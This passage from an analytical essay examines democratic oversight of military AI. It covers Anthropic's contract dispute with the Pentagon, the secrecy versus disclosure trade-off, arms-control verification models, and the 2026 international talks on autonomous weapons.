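The government's best evidence of a veto is Michael's later testimony about a meeting on 4 December 2025. He testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Nobody defending a base against missiles would have time for such a call. The parties could have avoided this problem by writing exceptions for missile defence into the contract. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

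Anthropic replied that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic could not stop an operation, and the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. An engine maker can tell an air force not to run its engines above a certain temperature without taking command of the air force. This comparison fits the limit on weapons, which rested on what Claude could do reliably, but it fits the limit on surveillance less well because that limit was partly a judgment about how the government should treat its citizens.

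Such a condition gives a company more power when it has fewer competitors. Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. While Claude was hard to replace, Anthropic could use its terms to restrict what the military did. Once ChatGPT and Grok were available, Anthropic's refusal meant that other companies supplied the software, but it may not have limited what the military could do with it. Competition therefore weakens the argument that companies' conditions threaten democracy, but it also makes those conditions a poor safeguard.

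Lin noted that nobody disputed the government's freedom to buy from someone else. If officials believed the country could not do without Claude, they could have tried the Defense Production Act, but they chose a security label instead. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

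### A supplier as an overseer

Anthropic's refusal made an unsettled question public. Before then, few voters could have known that the Pentagon wanted the contractual right to use commercial chatbots in autonomous weapons. The five Senate bills on military AI followed within months, though the war in Iran also drew senators' attention to the subject.

But a supplier is badly placed to oversee the military. It can't see how the military uses its model, and asking is risky. After the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael's memo still listed the questioning among the reasons to treat Anthropic as a threat. A supplier also answers to its owners and can drop its conditions whenever it chooses.

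A supplier is more useful for raising the kind of alarm McCubbins and Schwartz described. Unlike most people near a drone strike, its engineers know how the software fails, and they can speak to legislators in their own country. The government's treatment of Anthropic gives others a reason to keep quiet. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar penalties, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

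Congress could require the Pentagon to tell the defense committees whenever a supplier refuses or tries to limit a lethal use of its technology, and to include the supplier's test results. It could also forbid retaliation against the company for explaining its reasons. Elected legislators would then learn of the dispute even if the company preferred to settle it privately, and they would decide whether the limit should become law.

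## Rival states and the cost of disclosure

Anything the Pentagon tells Congress or the public about its weapons may also reach foreign governments. Opponents of closer oversight argue that whatever a democracy discloses helps its enemies, and that China and Russia, whose leaders answer to no free legislature, will field autonomous weapons sooner than democracies that stop to review theirs. If they are right, oversight could make a democracy more likely to lose a war, and defeat could destroy the institutions that oversight is supposed to protect.

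The argument depends on three claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- Oversight delays weapons by long enough to matter.
- Disclosure gives rivals details they can exploit.
- The first country to field a weapon gains a lasting advantage.

### Delay and the value of being first

No public record shows how long the Pentagon's senior reviews take, and even less is known about rivals' timetables. Outsiders therefore can't compare how fast the two sides would field a weapon with and without oversight. Programmes also run late for reasons other than oversight. The Replicator drone programme missed its target while members of Congress were complaining that they knew too little about it, so heavy congressional scrutiny probably didn't cause the delay.

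Closed governments have their own inefficiencies. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that Soviet political leaders in the 1980s concluded that their military was resisting foreign inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. A military that can hide waste from its own government may field weapons that are late or don't work. China's military today may be better run than the Soviet one was, but the lack of a free legislature doesn't guarantee that a country will field weapons quickly.

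Some who warn of a race also profit from it. Human Rights Watch notes that companies selling military AI repeat and amplify governments' claims of urgency.

History suggests that leads in weapons technology are short. In 1906 Britain's HMS Dreadnought made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Rivals could end a lead in autonomous weapons by copying them or finding a way to defeat them. Stealing software is easier than copying a battleship, though rivals may struggle to reproduce the combat data behind the software.

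The claims about delay and lasting advantage are also hard to reconcile. A three-month review would use up most of a four-month lead but little of a ten-year one, and only the ten-year lead is a lasting advantage. A short delay could still be decisive if war broke out during it, or if the first country to get a weapon could use it to stop others from getting one. The risk of war is a good reason to allow waivers for urgent needs. Nothing about drones suggests that the first country to field them could keep others from building their own.

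### Which facts help an enemy

Suppose a drone that hunts lorry-mounted rocket launchers stops pursuing one after losing sight of it for 12 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the lorry covers 167 metres in that time. An enemy who learned the figure could hang 170-metre nets over its roads and drive launchers through without stopping. The same enemy would gain no such advantage from learning that the Pentagon approved four autonomous weapons last year and waived the review of a fifth.

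| Fact | What overseers can judge with it | What an enemy could do with it | Who could safely see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for approval and use | Whether the rules are strict enough | Very little | The public |
| Number of weapons approved, refused and waived | Whether review ever stops a weapon | Little, unless the number points to one programme | The public |
| Number of civilians killed | Whether to continue a campaign | Use it as propaganda | The public |
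| Overall error rate | Whether the weapon is better than trained operators | Estimate how much to fear it | The public, after a delay |
| Error rates by weather and terrain | Where commanders should be allowed to use it | Move launchers when it performs worst | Cleared committees |
| Sensor and tracking limits | Whether the tests covered its weaknesses | Design nets and disguises | Cleared committees and their engineers |

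The United States has published the Directive since 2012, and no public evidence suggests that this has helped anyone defeat an American weapon. Publishing approval counts needs slightly more care, because if officials approved only one weapon in a year and a company had just opened a drone factory, a rival could guess which weapon it was. The Pentagon could avoid this by publishing totals for several years at once.

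Sharing the more sensitive facts with a committee adds some risk of a leak, but many other people already know them. Suppose 2,000 engineers, officials and soldiers know a drone's tracking limit, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 86.5%, and telling another 60 legislators and staff raises it to 87.3%. The increase could be larger, because legislators may be more likely than engineers to leak or more attractive to foreign spies. If only 20 people knew the secret, telling the same 60 would raise the risk far more.

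### Revealing a capability or hiding it

A country gains from revealing a weapon if its enemy then decides not to fight, and loses if the enemy finds a way to defeat the weapon instead. The outcome depends largely on how quickly and inexpensively the enemy can do so. Coe and Vaynman cite research by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may hide its strength even when this leads to war, because an opponent who knew of it would take effective countermeasures.

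Announcing that thousands of drones are guarding a strait may deter an invasion, because an enemy can't quickly do much about their number. But if a cyber weapon exploits a single flaw in an air defence network, the enemy's engineers can fix the flaw once they know about it. The launcher-hunting drone falls between these cases, because revealing its existence may deter an enemy, while revealing its tracking limit would help one. A government can announce the drone and keep the limit secret, so that voters at least learn that the weapon exists.

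Autonomy is hard to use as a threat. Rivals can count drones in a satellite photograph, but they can't see whether the drones choose their own targets, so they may dismiss a claim of autonomy as a bluff. A public demonstration would be more convincing, but foreign observers could study it for weaknesses.

### Inspections that expose weaknesses

If rivals could agree to limit autonomous weapons, a democracy would have less reason to fear falling behind. But each side would have to verify the other's compliance, and inspectors can also learn things that would help their own side win a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they argue that it is the main reason arms control is rare.

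In their model, a state that has promised not to arm may try to do so secretly. Let *a* be the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and *m* the chance that monitors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most its rival can offer as a reward for keeping the promise, *G* is the gain from arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying. If future gains count as much as present ones, the state will keep its promise only when:

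[*a* + *m*(1 − *a*)] × *S* ≥ *aG* − *k*

The left side is the chance that the rival finds out, multiplied by the reward the cheater then loses. The rival always finds out about a successful attempt. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. If *a* is 20%, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 2, the right side is 8. The rival must then find out at least 80% of the time, which requires *m* to be at least 75%.

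Now suppose that any inspection that detected more than 60% of attempts would also reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal. No inspection could then be both thorough enough and safe enough, so the two sides would keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off. A sensor that detected 75% of attempts and revealed nothing else would make the deal possible.

Iraq is the starkest historical case. When the United States invaded in 2003, Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. To confirm this beforehand, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he lived in them, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the searches to protect himself, and senior American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding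 weapons.

Democracies have also refused inspections. Between the world wars, Britain opposed them partly because its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". The great powers did agree to limit large warships, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction without permission.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in the most sensitive American factories. The two countries settled on narrower access and a sensor at one missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

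The trade-off is much milder for a democracy's own overseers, because a cleared committee isn't trying to defeat the country's armed forces. Coe and Vaynman suggest that rivals could use a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether each side has complied. A committee could do something similar for voters by examining a drone's sensor limits in secret and publishing only whether the drone met its standard. Voters would have to trust the committee, which a foreign government probably wouldn't do.

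### Why autonomy is hard to verify

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to see why states had managed to limit some and not others. They asked how easily an observer could tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy used it. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier because it exposes more unrelated secrets.

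| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: agreements that relied on each side's own intelligence | Drones since 2006 and cyber weapons: no agreements |

They say a technology falls into a "dead zone" for arms control when it has many uses and its military use is hard to recognise, and they expect this to happen with military AI. Any sign of what an AI system is for will probably lie deep in its source code, which no state wants to show a rival.

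Better surveillance may not help states agree to limit autonomous weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the missiles, which by then sat in underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better satellites won't do much for limits on autonomy, because satellites can't detect whether a weapon is autonomous.

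A drone that waits for an operator's approval may have the same body, camera, processor and explosive charge as one that doesn't. A drone without a radio couldn't receive approval, but having one doesn't prove that the drone will wait for it. Inspectors could read the software, but engineers could replace it within an hour. A digital fingerprint could confirm that a drone was carrying an approved version, but inspectors would first have to study that version, including its tracking limits. They also couldn't check drones they didn't know about.

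*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. There is no equivalent test for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its answers, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

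Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states behave instead of what they own. States might agree not to let weapons choose their own targets in cities. Nobody would need to inspect a factory, but other states would discover a violation only after an attack. Even then, investigators would have to show that a machine chose the target. The US military couldn't say whether AI had contributed to its own 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq, and a foreign investigator would find it much harder to tell.

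Rivals can also take smaller steps that reduce the risk of accidents without limiting weapons. For example, two navies could tell each other where they are testing autonomous boats. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that such confidence-building measures may be more realistic for now than formal arms control.

These difficulties are a good reason to doubt that a treaty would restrain China or Russia, but they don't prevent a democracy from checking its own weapons. Congress can order the Pentagon to hand over code and records.

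### Where international measures stand

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and 58 countries had signed up by November 2024, but not China or Russia. The declaration calls for legal reviews, realistic testing, training and a way to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. It isn't binding, and it gives no country a right to inspect another's weapons. Human Rights Watch criticises such declarations for abstract talk of "responsibility" that may obscure duties states already have under international law.

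The United Nations talks have gone on since 2014 under a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. JURIST reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules at the review conference in November 2026. The United States preferred voluntary standards, while Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons.

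The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November after a long dispute over wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a critical account of the final night. At about 2:00, delegates were considering a text under which the expert group would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

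The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC (2026)). The compromise commits states to drafting something but leaves the United States and Russia free to block binding rules.

Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States did this with landmines, banning them in a separate treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, so a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out the countries whose rivalry is the basis of the competition argument.

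A separate understanding between the United States and China is even less definite. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. In 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that President Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

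Without a text, nobody can say what "involve" requires. A commander who launches a drone and lets it choose its own target is involved in the attack, so the United States could keep the promise without changing the Directive. Congress can't check whether either country is complying until someone writes down what they agreed. The understanding could still lead to a firmer agreement. Vaynman argues in a later book that rivals sometimes turn informal understandings into lightly monitored agreements when political change makes the future uncertain.

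### Whether oversight makes a democracy stronger

Supporters of oversight reply that it helps a democracy compete, because outsiders catch faults that a secretive military would miss or hide. Before the Second World War, for example, the US Navy kept the magnetic detonator of its Mark 14 torpedo highly secret and tested very few torpedoes with live warheads. American crews went to war in 1941 with a weapon that ran too deep and often exploded early or not at all. The Navy took until late 1943 to correct the main faults. A few months of realistic tests in the 1930s might have prevented nearly two years of failures in combat.

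Submarine crews and their commanders exposed those faults, so the torpedo case supports realistic testing more directly than it supports legislative oversight. Legislators can insist on tests and pay for them, but they can also protect a bad weapon that their voters build. Colaresi found that democracies with strong oversight win more disputes, which also suggests that oversight helps, but the finding doesn't establish that oversight caused the wins.

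Human Rights Watch warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. An autonomous weapon that fails in battle can kill civilians and also gives the enemy a chance to study the failure, so testing it before deployment may protect both civilians and military secrets.

There is less evidence that oversight keeps allies' trust. Britain reportedly withheld some intelligence from the United States because it thought the boat strikes were illegal, which suggests that a country can lose useful information when an ally doubts its conduct. But that is one reported case, and it concerned the legality of the strikes rather than how the United States oversees its weapons.

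Disclosure can also damage an alliance. Britain had promised under the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack. When British ministers discussed arms inspections in 1933, one argument against inspections was that they would show France how little that promise was worth. Secrecy preserved French confidence for a time, but it left France relying on help that Britain was poorly equipped to give.
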